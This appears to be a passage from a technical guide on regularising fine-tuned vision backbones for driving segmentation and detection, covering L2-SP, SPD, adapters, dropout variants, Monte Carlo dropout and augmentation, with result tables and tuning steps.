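| Layer-wise learning rates | 72.1 | 54.5 | 17.6 |
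| Adapters | 71.9 | 56.5 | 15.4 |
| L2-SP | 73.5 | 56.7 | 16.8 |
| SPD | 74.3 | 60.1 | 14.2 |

L2-SP gained 12.7 points on corrupted images and 7.4 on clean ones, so more than half of its gain on corrupted images came from a generally better model and the rest from a smaller drop between clean and corrupted images. For SPD the split is about even. The researchers tuned SPD's regularisation strength on clean validation images, so the corrupted images did not influence it.

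L2-SP gave a very different result in a sweep on DomainNet, a classification benchmark of images in several styles. The model was a CLIP backbone fine-tuned on clip art, and its out-of-distribution score is the accuracy on photos, sketches, paintings and quick drawings.

| Penalty and strength | Distance moved | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
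| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

Weaker L2-SP penalties scored within about a point of no penalty at all, and strong ones drastically lowered both scores. Two runs ended at the same distance from the pretrained weights, 0.34, yet the SPD run scored four points higher than the other on the other styles. Staying close to the pretrained weights is therefore not enough by itself, and which layers change also seems to matter.

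At an L2-SP strength of 0.1, accuracy probably collapsed to 27 per cent because the penalty also kept the head close to its untrained starting values. The paper applies L2-SP to all parameters, which may include the head. Holding the backbone still should not cause such a large drop, since a frozen CLIP backbone with a well-trained head reached 78 per cent on ImageNet in the same paper. Exempting the head from L2-SP is therefore safer.

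The paper does not explain why L2-SP helped so much on PASCAL-Context and not on DomainNet. The most likely reason is that plain fine-tuning was a weak baseline on PASCAL-Context, where it did badly even on clean images and nearly every constraint improved it. The DomainNet runs already used stochastic depth (randomly skipping blocks during training), strong augmentation and ordinary weight decay, so there was less overfitting for L2-SP to remove. The shifts also differ, since a blurred photo resembles the original much more than a sketch resembles clip art. No experiment tests these explanations separately, and neither dataset contains driving data.

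### Detectors: some backbones lose more than others

In *Mind the Backbone*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuning on driving data and found that the harm it does depends heavily on the backbone. They trained a decoder on each of 14 frozen backbones, then measured the relative gradient norm, which is the size of the loss gradient divided by the size of the weights, averaged over the backbone. A large value means fitting the training data would change the backbone a lot.

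For each backbone, they divided the gain from fine-tuning on changed images by the gain on familiar ones. With Cityscapes as training data, this ratio's correlation with the relative gradient norm was −0.73 on BDD100K and −0.60 on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to Cityscapes images. Backbones with large relative gradients tended to improve less on changed images relative to familiar ones, or to get worse on them. The relative gradient norm is therefore useful as a warning, but too imprecise to set a cutoff for accepting a backbone.

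Richer pretraining can raise the risk of losing robustness during fine-tuning. On Cityscapes, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had a relative gradient norm of 0.53, and one pretrained on Instagram photos had 0.89. Architecture matters even more. Adding blocks that multiply each channel by a learned factor between 0 and 1 reduced the ImageNet model's norm to 0.04.

The table gives their driving results for two backbones. The scores are AP for instance segmentation, in which the model outlines each object separately. The penalty is a version of L2-SP that weights each squared distance from the pretrained weights by the relative gradient norm and does not apply to the decoder.

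| Backbone | Training | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | BDD100K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, Instagram | Backbone frozen | 28.3 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| | Everything at once | 33.5 | 12.8 | 5.1 |
| | Decoder first | 34.7 | 14.8 | 5.5 |
| | Decoder first, with penalty | 34.5 | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | Backbone frozen | 31.1 | 14.7 | 7.8 |
| | Everything at once | 35.8 | 18.1 | 9.7 |
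| | Decoder first | 37.1 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| | Decoder first, with penalty | 37.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the ResNet's score on Cityscapes but lowered it in the changed conditions, which is the pattern Kumar and colleagues describe. The penalty added more than four points in both changed conditions and barely lowered the Cityscapes score. Fine-tuning improved ConvNeXt in every condition, and the penalty added little.

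The decoder-first runs also trained for longer, because Saito and colleagues trained the decoder for a full schedule and then the whole network for another. Some of the gain may come from this extra training. They chose the penalty strength using watercolour paintings and a model trained on ordinary photos, then reused it unchanged, so the driving scores did not influence it. The best BDD100K score is 11.7, less than a third of the Cityscapes score, so most of the performance gap under shift remains with these methods.

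### Full, frozen or lightly adapted in driving segmentation

The standard comparison for segmentation is to train on GTA5's game images and average mIoU over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison with five vision foundation models, and its results are the first five rows below. The last two rows average the scores of Hümmer and colleagues over the same three datasets. Their fully fine-tuned model is called VLTSeg.

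| Backbone | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Rein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 52.4 | 51.1 | 57.4 |
| MAE | 43.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| SAM | 54.2 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| EVA02 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| DINOv2 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| CLIP (VLTSeg recipe) | 53.4 | 56.0 | – |
| EVA-02-CLIP (VLTSeg recipe) | 54.6 | 63.2 | – |

Wei and colleagues propose an adapter called Rein. After each frozen layer, a small module compares the features of every image patch with a set of learned vectors, then computes a correction and adds it to the features before the next layer. Rein has about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 304 million parameters in most of the backbones.

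Only CLIP scored higher frozen than fully fine-tuned, and under the VLTSeg recipe it too scored higher fully fine-tuned. CLIP's frozen scores differ by one point between the two recipes and its fully fine-tuned scores by almost five, so full fine-tuning seems much more sensitive to the recipe. Hümmer and colleagues stopped after only 5,000 steps to avoid overfitting to the game images, and such a short schedule limits how far the backbone can drift from its pretrained weights.

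This weakens the case for Rein somewhat. Rein beat full fine-tuning on all five backbones, but by only 0.1 points for MAE and by 6.3 for CLIP. Rein reached 63.6 with EVA02, while VLTSeg reached 63.2 with a related backbone and no added modules, so a careful full fine-tune may be nearly as good.

Training few parameters does not guarantee robustness either. On EVA02, LoRA scored 55.5, slightly below the frozen backbone, while AdaptFormer, another kind of adapter, scored 62.6. On DINOv2, both scored 62.7.

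Later methods choose more carefully which parts of the backbone to train. *SoMA* (2024) splits each weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition and trains only the minor ones, on the assumption that the major ones hold the general knowledge. With DINOv2, its average scores ranged from 68.3 to 70.8 across several synthetic-to-real settings. *FisherTune* (2025) guides tuning with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each weight. It reports an average lead of 4.3 points over Rein across five backbones. The advantage was clear where pretraining differed most from segmentation. On EVA02, *FisherTune* gained 6.6 points, while the adapter methods gained 1.7.

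### How much of the progress comes from the backbone

*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* compares a long list of models trained on GTA5. RobustNet, a 2021 method with an older ResNet backbone, averages 37.4 mIoU on the three real datasets. Rein averages 64.3, and the paper's own method, SIFR, averages 68.6. RobustNet and SIFR use different backbones, so the 31-point gap between them can't be credited to better regularisation alone.

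Putting the frozen DINOv2 result between them separates most of the two effects:

| Step | Average mIoU | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RobustNet, ResNet | 37.4 | – |
| DINOv2, frozen, new decoder only | 61.1 | +23.7 |
| DINOv2 with Rein | 64.3 | +3.2 |
| SIFR, with frozen CLIP and DINOv2 | 68.6 | +4.3 |

About three quarters of the improvement came before anyone adapted the new backbone. The decoder also changed, and it accounts for some of this gain. But SoMA scored only 45.5 with a ResNet-101 and the same type of decoder, so the decoder cannot account for most of it.

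Even SIFR's last 4.3 points aren't purely a gain from regularisation, because SIFR also adds a second backbone and text descriptions of the classes. The only results without its two new modules, which filter the features by spatial frequency, are for models trained on Cityscapes. For those models, the average over BDD100K and Mapillary was 68.8 for Rein, 70.9 for SIFR without the modules and 73.0 with them, so the modules account for about half of SIFR's lead over Rein.

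The researchers also chose the settings behind SIFR's 73.0 average by their scores on these same test sets. Changing only the number of learned query vectors moved the average between 72.0 and 73.0. The GTA5 comparison doesn't establish which method is best, because SIFR leads the next method by only 0.1 points and the comparison leaves out SoMA and FisherTune.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) report 65.5 in *Rein++* for a frozen DINOv2 of the same size as the one that scored 61.1 in the earlier Rein paper. They raised the test resolution for Cityscapes, which they expected to increase scores slightly, but scores on the other two datasets rose as well. This unexplained 4.4-point difference is larger than Rein's gain over the frozen backbone.

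In the tests with frozen backbones, larger models did not reliably score higher. The giant version of DINOv2 scored 65.1, slightly below the large version, and InternVL, with six billion parameters, scored 61.1.

DINOv2's developers used Cityscapes to select its pretraining images, which gives it an advantage that average scores don't show. Hümmer and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason, since its Cityscapes score is not a clean test on an unseen dataset. But DINOv2 also led the frozen backbones in the first Rein paper on BDD100K and Mapillary, so the overlap can't explain its whole lead.

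### The BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested segmentation under conditions closer to those a vehicle faces. In its main track, entrants could train only on Cityscapes. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes six test sets, which include real bad weather, real unfamiliar objects on the road, and Cityscapes images with added raindrops or lens flare. The challenge ranked entries by the harmonic mean of two scores. One covers accuracy and how well confidence separates correct pixel predictions from wrong ones, and the other covers detection of unfamiliar objects.

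Kerssies and colleagues won with 77.9, and the best entry from another team in their table scored 67.8. They fine-tuned all of DINOv2 and used a single linear layer as the decoder. They report no run with a frozen or lightly adapted backbone, so their result does not show that full fine-tuning beats adapters.

Their experiments do isolate the effect of pretraining the backbone better than any other driving result discussed here. They compare two small transformers of equal size, trained with the same linear decoder, one pretrained as DINOv2 and the other on ImageNet. Averaged over the changed conditions, the DINOv2 model scored 66.5 mIoU and the ImageNet model 44.9.

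The simple decoder won because of its confidence estimates. On the largest DINOv2, the more complex Mask2Former decoder had slightly better mIoU, 78.2 against the simple decoder's 77.6. But its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.0 points against 1.8, and its ranking score was 64.5 against 76.1. The choice of decoder can therefore matter more than mIoU shows. Vu and colleagues found that entries in a second track, which could train on up to seven datasets, did no better than those trained on Cityscapes alone.

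### Choosing how much of the backbone to train

No single fine-tuning setting works best on every backbone, so choosing one takes a few runs. The runs should all use the same decoder, image resolution and test images.

1. Compare candidate backbones frozen, training only the decoder. Differences between backbones are often larger than differences between fine-tuning methods, and these runs are cheap. Check whether any test dataset influenced the pretraining.
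2. Keep the best frozen model as the baseline and as the starting point for the next runs. Measure its relative gradient norm if several backbones score about the same, and prefer the lower value.
3. From there, fine-tune everything with the backbone at a tenth of the decoder's learning rate. Save checkpoints early, since a few thousand steps may be enough on synthetic data. Train one adapter for comparison.
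4. Score every run on held-out data from the training conditions and on at least one condition that was absent from training, such as another city or night.
5. If full fine-tuning wins on the familiar data but loses to the frozen model on the withheld condition, the backbone is probably losing useful features. Add L2-SP or SPD to the backbone, leave the decoder free, and sweep the strength, including zero. If the adapter already matches the best of these runs, use it.
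6. If full fine-tuning wins on both, keep it. One run with a mild penalty is still worthwhile, because it cost Saito and colleagues at most 0.4 points on Cityscapes.
7. If the frozen model is far behind on both, as MAE was, the pretrained features don't suit the task. Train the early layers too, and avoid steep layer-wise learning rates.

Available memory sometimes determines the choice of method. L2-SP and SPD need an extra copy of the pretrained weights, which takes about 1.2 gigabytes for 304 million parameters at 32 bits each and fits on most training hardware. Wei and colleagues could not run full fine-tuning on the six-billion-parameter InternVL, but with *Rein++* they trained 0.4 per cent of its parameters using about 24 gigabytes.

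## Setting dropout and related random masking

Weight decay, L2-SP and SPD act on a network's weights. Dropout acts on the values that pass between its layers and keeps the network from depending on any single one. With a drop rate p, it replaces each value x by

x̃ = m x / (1 − p)

where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The division keeps the average unchanged. At p = 0.5, for example, a value of 2 becomes either 0 or 4. Dropout is normally off once training ends, and because of the rescaling the next layer still gets inputs of the usual average size.

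*Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) uses a setting of 0.9 to mean that 90 per cent of the values are dropped, while *DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) uses it to mean that 90 per cent are kept. All rates below give the share dropped.

### Masking feature maps

Dropping single values does little to regularise a convolutional layer, because neighbouring positions in each of its output maps, called channels, hold nearly the same information. If dropout removes one value from the middle of a pedestrian, the next layer can still detect the pedestrian from the values around it. A typical filter in that layer reads a 3 × 3 patch of each channel, and at a drop rate of 30 per cent, dropout removes all nine values in a patch only about once in 50,000 times.

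The remedies all remove related values together. Channel dropout zeroes an entire channel, so nearby pixels cannot supply the missing information (*Channel DropBlock*, 2021). DropBlock zeroes a square patch of a channel. Stochastic depth skips a block of layers, which works only where a skip connection carries the input past that block. Input-patch masking hides squares of the image before the network processes it.

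Ghiasi and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The scores are in-distribution accuracy on general photos, in per cent.

| Method | Share dropped | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 76.5 |
| Cutout (one square of the input image) | – | 76.5 |
| Dropout | 30% | 76.8 |
| Stochastic depth | 10% | 77.1 |
| Channel dropout | 10% | 77.4 |
| DropBlock | 10% | 78.1 |

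The comparison is somewhat biased towards DropBlock, because Ghiasi and colleagues also applied it to the skip connections and raised its rate gradually during training, while they applied dropout and channel dropout only to the convolution branches. They also chose the best rates using the same images on which they report results. Still, DropBlock helped object detection on everyday photos, raising a detector's AP from 36.8 to 38.4.

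DropBlock has two settings, the share p to drop and the side s of the square. On a square map of side f, the algorithm picks each possible block centre with probability

γ = (p / s²) × f² / (f − s + 1)²

On a 64 × 64 map with p = 0.1 and s = 7, γ is about 0.0025. With 3,364 possible centres, about eight blocks of 49 positions are dropped, or a tenth of the map if none overlap.

The best block size on ImageNet was 7, but this may not suit driving images. For ImageNet's 224-pixel images, the last feature map of a ResNet-50 is 7 × 7, so a block of 7 removes the whole channel. On a full Cityscapes image, the same layer produces a 64 × 32 map and the block covers only 2.4 per cent of it, although it can still hide a distant pedestrian completely.

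Masking patches of the input may still help in driving, even though Cutout had no effect on ImageNet. *MICDrop* (Yang, Hoyer and colleagues, 2024) builds on MIC, which masks parts of the camera image so that the network learns to use context. MICDrop masks features instead and adds estimated depth. Adding it to the best MIC model raised mIoU on Cityscapes by a further 0.7 points, so the two kinds of masking seem compatible. Both methods are domain adaptation, because they train on unlabelled Cityscapes images.

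### The clash with batch normalisation

Batch normalisation stores a running estimate of each feature's variance during training and divides by its square root in use. Dropout preserves a feature's average but increases its variance. Switching dropout off therefore leaves the stored variance too large, as *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (2018) shows. For a feature with mean c and variance v, the variance during training is

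(c² + v)/(1 − p) − c²

With c = 1, v = 1 and p = 0.5, the variance is 3 in training but 1 in use. In use, the layer divides by 1.73 instead of 1, so the standard deviation of its output is only 58 per cent of its training value. Later normalisation layers can amplify the error.

The simplest fix is to place dropout after the last batch normalisation layer, for example just before the output layer. Another, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (2016), is to pass data through the trained network with dropout off and update only the stored variances. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, computes its statistics afresh for each input, so it has no stored variance to correct.

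The benefit of masking can outweigh the mismatch. Ghiasi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation after every convolution, and all the feature-masking methods in the table still improved it.

### How dropout divides the work between two cues

For a linear model it is possible to work out exactly what dropout does, and the result differs from weight decay in a way that matters under fog. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, give the general derivation. Suppose the model predicts ŷ = Σ wⱼxⱼ, and dropout masks its inputs. Each masked input keeps its mean xⱼ and gains a variance of xⱼ² p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the variances add up, and the expected squared error on one example is

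(y − ŷ)² + (p/(1 − p)) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

Averaged over the training data, the second term is an L2 penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the mean square of its feature, so it penalises weights on features with larger values more heavily.

In the earlier weight decay example, shape equals y, brightness equals 3y, and weight decay let brightness contribute nine times as much as shape. With a as the weight on shape, b as the weight on brightness and k = p/(1 − p), dropout instead minimises

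(1 − a − 3b)² + k(a² + 9b²)

The contributions a and 3b enter this expression in the same way, so they are equal, at 1/(2 + k) each. At p = 0.5 each cue contributes a third, and the output for a pedestrian is 0.67. If fog removes brightness, half of that output remains, compared with a tenth under weight decay. Changing the units of brightness doesn't affect these results. *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014) points out this invariance, which ordinary L2 penalties lack.

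However, the equal split is between features, and a network may represent one cue with many features. If ten identical features encode brightness and one encodes shape, the same calculation gives shape only an eleventh of the output.

Dropping features at different rates changes how much the model relies on each one. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) gives a more general formula, in which a feature that survives with probability α gets a penalty factor of 1/α − 1. If training drops brightness 80 per cent of the time and shape 50 per cent, the factors are 4 and 1, and shape supplies four fifths of the output. An engineer who knows which input is likely to fail could drop it more often in training.

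None of this carries over reliably to a deep network. Even for logistic regression, the L2 form is only an approximation. Wager and colleagues found it accurate for most of training, but *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) proves that the series behind it doesn't converge in general and calls its use ill-founded. In a deep network, the features also change during training, so dropout can lead earlier layers to produce more copies of brightness. The linear result explains why dropout might help in fog, but the effect still has to be tested.

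### Very high dropout during fine-tuning

Zhang and Bottou used dropout to make a fine-tuned model rely on more of its pretrained features. Ordinary training tends to leave out a feature that adds nothing to the ones already in use, even if it would be useful in other conditions. They dropped 90 per cent of the values in the last representation before the output layer, so each training step used only a random tenth.

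They tested this on four image classification benchmarks, each with four sub-datasets that differ in style, source or location. They held out each sub-dataset in turn for testing and trained on the other three, choosing the learning rate and weight decay by pooled source validation. The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Fine-tuning method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
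| Plain | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Weight averaging within one run | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| Ensemble within one run | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| Weight averaging across runs | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Ensemble across runs | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| 90% dropout | 74.0 | 71.4 |

Very high dropout beat both weight averaging and ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. Combining very high dropout with an ensemble raised the ResNet-50 score only slightly further, to 74.6. The gain for ViT-L, a large vision transformer, was less than half as big, and there was no gain on one of the four benchmarks.

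The exact rate mattered less than using dropout at all. Averaging their results by rate gives an accuracy on the unseen sub-datasets of 72.0 with no dropout, 73.3 at 50 per cent, 74.0 at 90 and 73.5 at 95. A rate of 50 per cent gave about two thirds of the largest gain. Without source validation results, this comparison doesn't show whether choosing the rate by source validation would have led to 90 per cent.

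Pretraining had a larger effect. With standard ImageNet pretraining of a ResNet-50, 90 per cent dropout raised the average from 70.0 to 70.6. With heavier augmentation during pretraining, it raised the average from 72.0 to 74.0. Plain fine-tuning of the better-pretrained network therefore beat very high dropout on the standard one. For a network trained from scratch on one benchmark, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50 per cent lowered accuracy in both familiar and changed conditions. The proposed explanation is that a network under such heavy masking can reuse features but can hardly create new ones.

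All these experiments classify whole images, and none uses driving data. The dataset closest to a change of place is Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from cameras at different locations, where dropout raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 51.0% to 53.9%. Segmentation and detection also depend on a decoder that starts from random weights, and very high dropout could slow its training. The safest first test seems to be applying very high dropout only at the final layer of an already trained decoder.

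### Published rates and an order for tuning

In *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?*, Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision transformers on several datasets with combinations of cameras, lidar and other sensors. Their recipe is a recent example from driving, and the table lists it alongside the others.

| Recipe | Data | Masking | Share dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
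| Montello and colleagues, segmentation | Driving, including Cityscapes and BDD100K | Stochastic depth | 10% |
| Montello and colleagues, detection | Driving, including KITTI | Stochastic depth | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Driving, GTA5 to Cityscapes | Blocks of colour and depth features | Varies during training |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | ImageNet, not driving | DropBlock | Rises from 0 to 10% |
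| Zhang and Bottou | Four image benchmarks, not driving | Dropout before the output layer | 90% |

Montello and colleagues use the same 10 per cent rate for both tasks and for datasets of very different sizes, so it looks like a default. A stated rate for stochastic depth can also be ambiguous, because many implementations apply it in full only to the last block and reduce it linearly to zero at the first. In a network of 12 blocks, a rate of 10 per cent then means that 0.6 blocks are skipped per step on average, compared with 1.2 if every block uses the full rate.

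The order below is a practical suggestion. As with fine-tuning, each run should be scored on familiar data and on at least one withheld condition.

1. Keep the recipe's own rates while choosing the learning rate and weight decay. Check that no batch normalisation layer comes directly after dropout.
2. Sweep stochastic depth, if the backbone supports it, at 0, 10 and 20 per cent.
3. Sweep dropout before the output layer. With a pretrained backbone, try 0, 50 and 90 per cent. When training from scratch, stay below 50.
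4. For a convolutional backbone, try DropBlock with the block size fixed at 7. Ghiasi and colleagues used rates between 5 and 25 per cent and found that a gradual increase from zero made the result less sensitive to the final rate. Sweep the block size only after choosing the rate.
5. Repeat the best run with less weight decay and with a longer schedule. Dropout and weight decay both restrict the model, so together they can be too strong, and masked training often takes longer. Ghiasi and colleagues trained for 270 passes through the data instead of the usual 90.

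### Losing a whole sensor

A vehicle with several sensors may lose one on the road, when a lens fogs up or a connector fails. Montello and colleagues simulated this with models for DSEC, a driving dataset that includes data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. They fine-tuned on ordinary camera images, event data and depth maps together, then replaced some of these inputs with black images at test time. The table compares the mIoU of their own pretrained model under this test with that of versions fine-tuned on exactly the inputs listed.

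| Inputs available | Fine-tuned on all three | Fine-tuned on these inputs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera, event, depth | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Camera, event | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| Camera, depth | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| Camera | 59.2 | 64.3 |
| Event, depth | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Event | 5.3 | 52.2 |

Event data alone are enough to reach 52.2 mIoU, but the model fine-tuned on all three inputs reached only 5.3 when given only event data. It had never been trained to use event data without the camera. When only the camera remained, detection suffered more than segmentation. The model fine-tuned on all three inputs scored 30.4 AP, compared with 46.8 for the camera-only model.

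The test is also milder than a real camera failure in one respect. Montello and colleagues compute depth maps from pairs of camera images, so if a camera failed, the depth map could be lost too. The event-only row may therefore be closer to a real failure than the row with event and depth.

The obvious countermeasure is sensor-stream dropout, in which the engineer replaces one sensor's entire input at some training steps with the placeholder the vehicle will use when that sensor fails. The remaining inputs should keep their normal scale, because a real failure doesn't amplify them. In the linear model, masking a whole stream penalises its total contribution. Two equally informative sensors then contribute equally, even if one supplies ten features and the other only one, which solves the problem of the copied brightness features.

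Montello and colleagues did not test this during fine-tuning, and they leave closing the gap to the specialised models to future work. Their pretraining is closer to such a test because it masks most image patches and varies the share kept from each sensor. But the collapse in the table occurred after that pretraining, so the pretraining did not prevent it.

Yang and colleagues tested a milder version, using colour images and depth maps estimated from them. Adding depth without masking raised mIoU on Cityscapes from 68.3 to 69.1. Masking the two inputs at random and independently left the average at 69.1 and made results vary more between runs, probably because it sometimes hid the same region in both. Complementary masking, which hides each block in one input and keeps it in the other, raised mIoU to 70.1. This suggests that it is better never to hide the same region in both inputs, but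 both were present at test time, so the result does not show how well the model works when a sensor is missing.

### Leaving dropout on at test time

Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout active at inference and passes the same image through the network several times, using different masks each time, so the predictions differ slightly. Their average is the output, and the disagreement between them serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Defensive Perception* (2023) adds Monte Carlo dropout to an already trained driving segmentation model by inserting dropout after every 2D convolution.

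A network trained without masking hasn't learned to tolerate dropout added afterwards. In ImageNet tests by Ghiasi and colleagues, the accuracy of such a network fell quickly once they began dropping features. If its predictions differ from one mask to the next, some of that difference therefore comes from the masks themselves, whatever the image.

The method is also slow, since twenty passes per image at ten images a second requires 200 passes a second. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) identifies latency and memory as critical for deployed segmentation, and describes earlier work that trains a second network to reproduce the uncertainty in one pass. If dropout acts only before the output layer, the vehicle can run the backbone once per image and repeat only the dropout and output layer.

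Disagreement between passes can also guide training. *Adversarial Dropout Regularization* (Saito, Ushiku and colleagues, 2017) trains a classifier to give different predictions for the same unlabelled target image under different dropout masks, while the backbone learns features that reduce the difference. This moves target images away from class boundaries, but it requires images from the target domain.

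How well Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty works under shift depends on the shift. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On Cityscapes images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.846 and the ordinary uncertainty from a single pass scored 0.815. In a driving simulator, with models trained at midday and tested through to dusk and in rain, dropout scored 0.843 and the single pass 0.854. The gap in the simulator was wider on a second ranking measure, with 0.730 for dropout and 0.818 for the single pass. Changing light and rain are closer to what a vehicle meets than most of the artificial corruptions, so dropout's repeated passes may bring no benefit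 where it is most needed.

The two-cue example shows one way this can happen. At p = 0.5, shape and brightness each contribute a third on average, and the standard deviation between passes is 0.47. When fog removes brightness, the output halves and becomes less accurate, but the standard deviation falls to 0.33 because only shape still varies.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee good calibration, because a model can be overconfident everywhere and still be less confident on the pixels it misclassifies. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained a plain model on Cityscapes and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.5 points on Cityscapes and 9.6 on BDD100K. They did not test Monte Carlo dropout. Engineers who want to use Monte Carlo dropout should compare it with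 a single pass on real images from a withheld condition, and set any warning threshold on those images instead of on clear-weather data.

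## Adding augmentation, feature normalisation and weight averaging

Dropout hides information at random, regardless of what will change on the road, but other regularisers rely on assumptions about the change. Image augmentation helps if engineers can imitate the change in the training images. Feature normalisation helps if the change mostly alters simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each feature. Weight averaging requires the weakest assumption, that part of a model's error in new conditions comes from chance effects in a single training run.

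### Colour jitter and the two cues

Image augmentation alters the training images at random while the labels stay valid. Colour jitter changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which makes sense if the vehicle will meet different light but the same shapes. (Lidar detectors need other augmentations, such as moving or removing points.)

The earlier pedestrian example shows what jitter does. Shape equals y, brightness equals 3y, and weight decay lets brightness supply nine tenths of the output. Suppose jitter multiplies brightness by a random factor with mean 1 and variance v. With a as the weight on shape and b as the weight on brightness, the layer then minimises, on average,

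(1 − a − 3b)² + 9vb² + λ(a² + b²)

The new middle term penalises the contribution of brightness, 3b, but not that of shape. At the minimum, a/(3b) = 1/9 + v/λ. If the factor has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, v is 0.04, and with λ = 0.01 shape contributes about four times as much as brightness. If fog removes brightness, the output falls to 0.80 instead of 0.1.

Colour jitter does harm where colour helps to distinguish classes. In *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Kim, Lee and An, 2025), colour distortion raised an off-road model's mIoU on familiar data from 87.3 to 87.8. But the score for artificial ground fell from 93.6 to 92.5, perhaps because colour helps to tell asphalt from soil.

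### Plain augmentations on driving images

Schwonberg, El Bouazati and colleagues (2023) ran the most systematic test of simple augmentations for driving in *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*. They trained a ResNet-101 model on Synthia, a set of 9,400 rendered street images, and tested it on Cityscapes. They chose each run's checkpoint using held-out Synthia images. The table gives mIoU over 16 classes.

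| Augmentation | Cityscapes mIoU |
| --- | --- |
| Resizing only | 29.3 |
| Random crop | 35.4 |
| Random crop and blur | 37.0 |
| Random crop and elastic warping | 36.4 |
| Random crop and simulated fog | 36.1 |
| Random crop and simulated rain | 34.8 |
| Random crop and simulated snow | 34.5 |
| Random crop and colour jitter | 34.2 |
| Random crop and simulated sun flare | 31.7 |
| Elastic warping and rescaled crop | 37.8 |
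| Blur, rain, warping, local contrast and rescaled crop | 31.9 |

Random cropping brought most of the gain. Cityscapes has no heavy rain or snow, so the weather rows show only how augmenting with simulated weather affects performance in good conditions. In Xu and colleagues' fixed-camera weather recipe, simulated weather helped when used moderately but hurt when used constantly.

The best pair scored 37.8, matching several specialised domain-generalisation methods such as RobustNet (37.2) and AdvStyle (37.6), while the best methods reached 40.9. The paper's headline figure is 39.5, but Schwonberg and colleagues selected that checkpoint using Cityscapes, the target dataset.

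Even 37.8 is a somewhat optimistic figure, because the pair is the one that scored best on Cityscapes out of 32 combinations, although its checkpoint was chosen using source validation. The combination with the highest Synthia score reached only 35.4 on Cityscapes, the same as random cropping alone. An engineer without target images would therefore probably have gained nothing from the search.

Changing the network made a larger difference. With random cropping only, DAFormer, a transformer model, scored 42.6 on Cityscapes, while the ResNet in the same comparison scored 34.7. With the best pair of augmentations, DAFormer scored 42.0.

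Other settings changed along with the architecture, including the optimiser, batch size and length of training. The learning rate alone has a large effect. Across four rates, DAFormer's score ranged from 34.4 to 42.5 on Cityscapes, but only from 68.8 to 70.6 on Synthia. The rate with the best Synthia score gave only 38.8 on Cityscapes.

### Mixing styles

Colour jitter makes fairly small changes. Style mixing makes larger ones, on the assumption that an image's colour and texture statistics depend on where and how someone took it, while its layout determines the labels. Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*, split each image x into a normalised image x̄ and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each colour channel:

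x = σx̄ + μ

AdvStyle moves these six numbers in the direction that increases the model's loss, then trains on both the original and the altered image. With a ResNet-50 trained on GTA5, it raised average mIoU on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary from 27.4 to 37.4. Changing the six numbers at random raised it to 33.1, so more than half of the gain can be had without searching for difficult styles.

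In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) restyled GTA5 images to look like paintings. They replaced the means and standard deviations of each image's features with those of a painting's features, then converted the result back into pixels. Using styles from 10,000 paintings worked better than restyling each image three times from a pool of 15. Paintings also worked better than styles taken from the real test datasets, so the new styles don't have to resemble the target domain.

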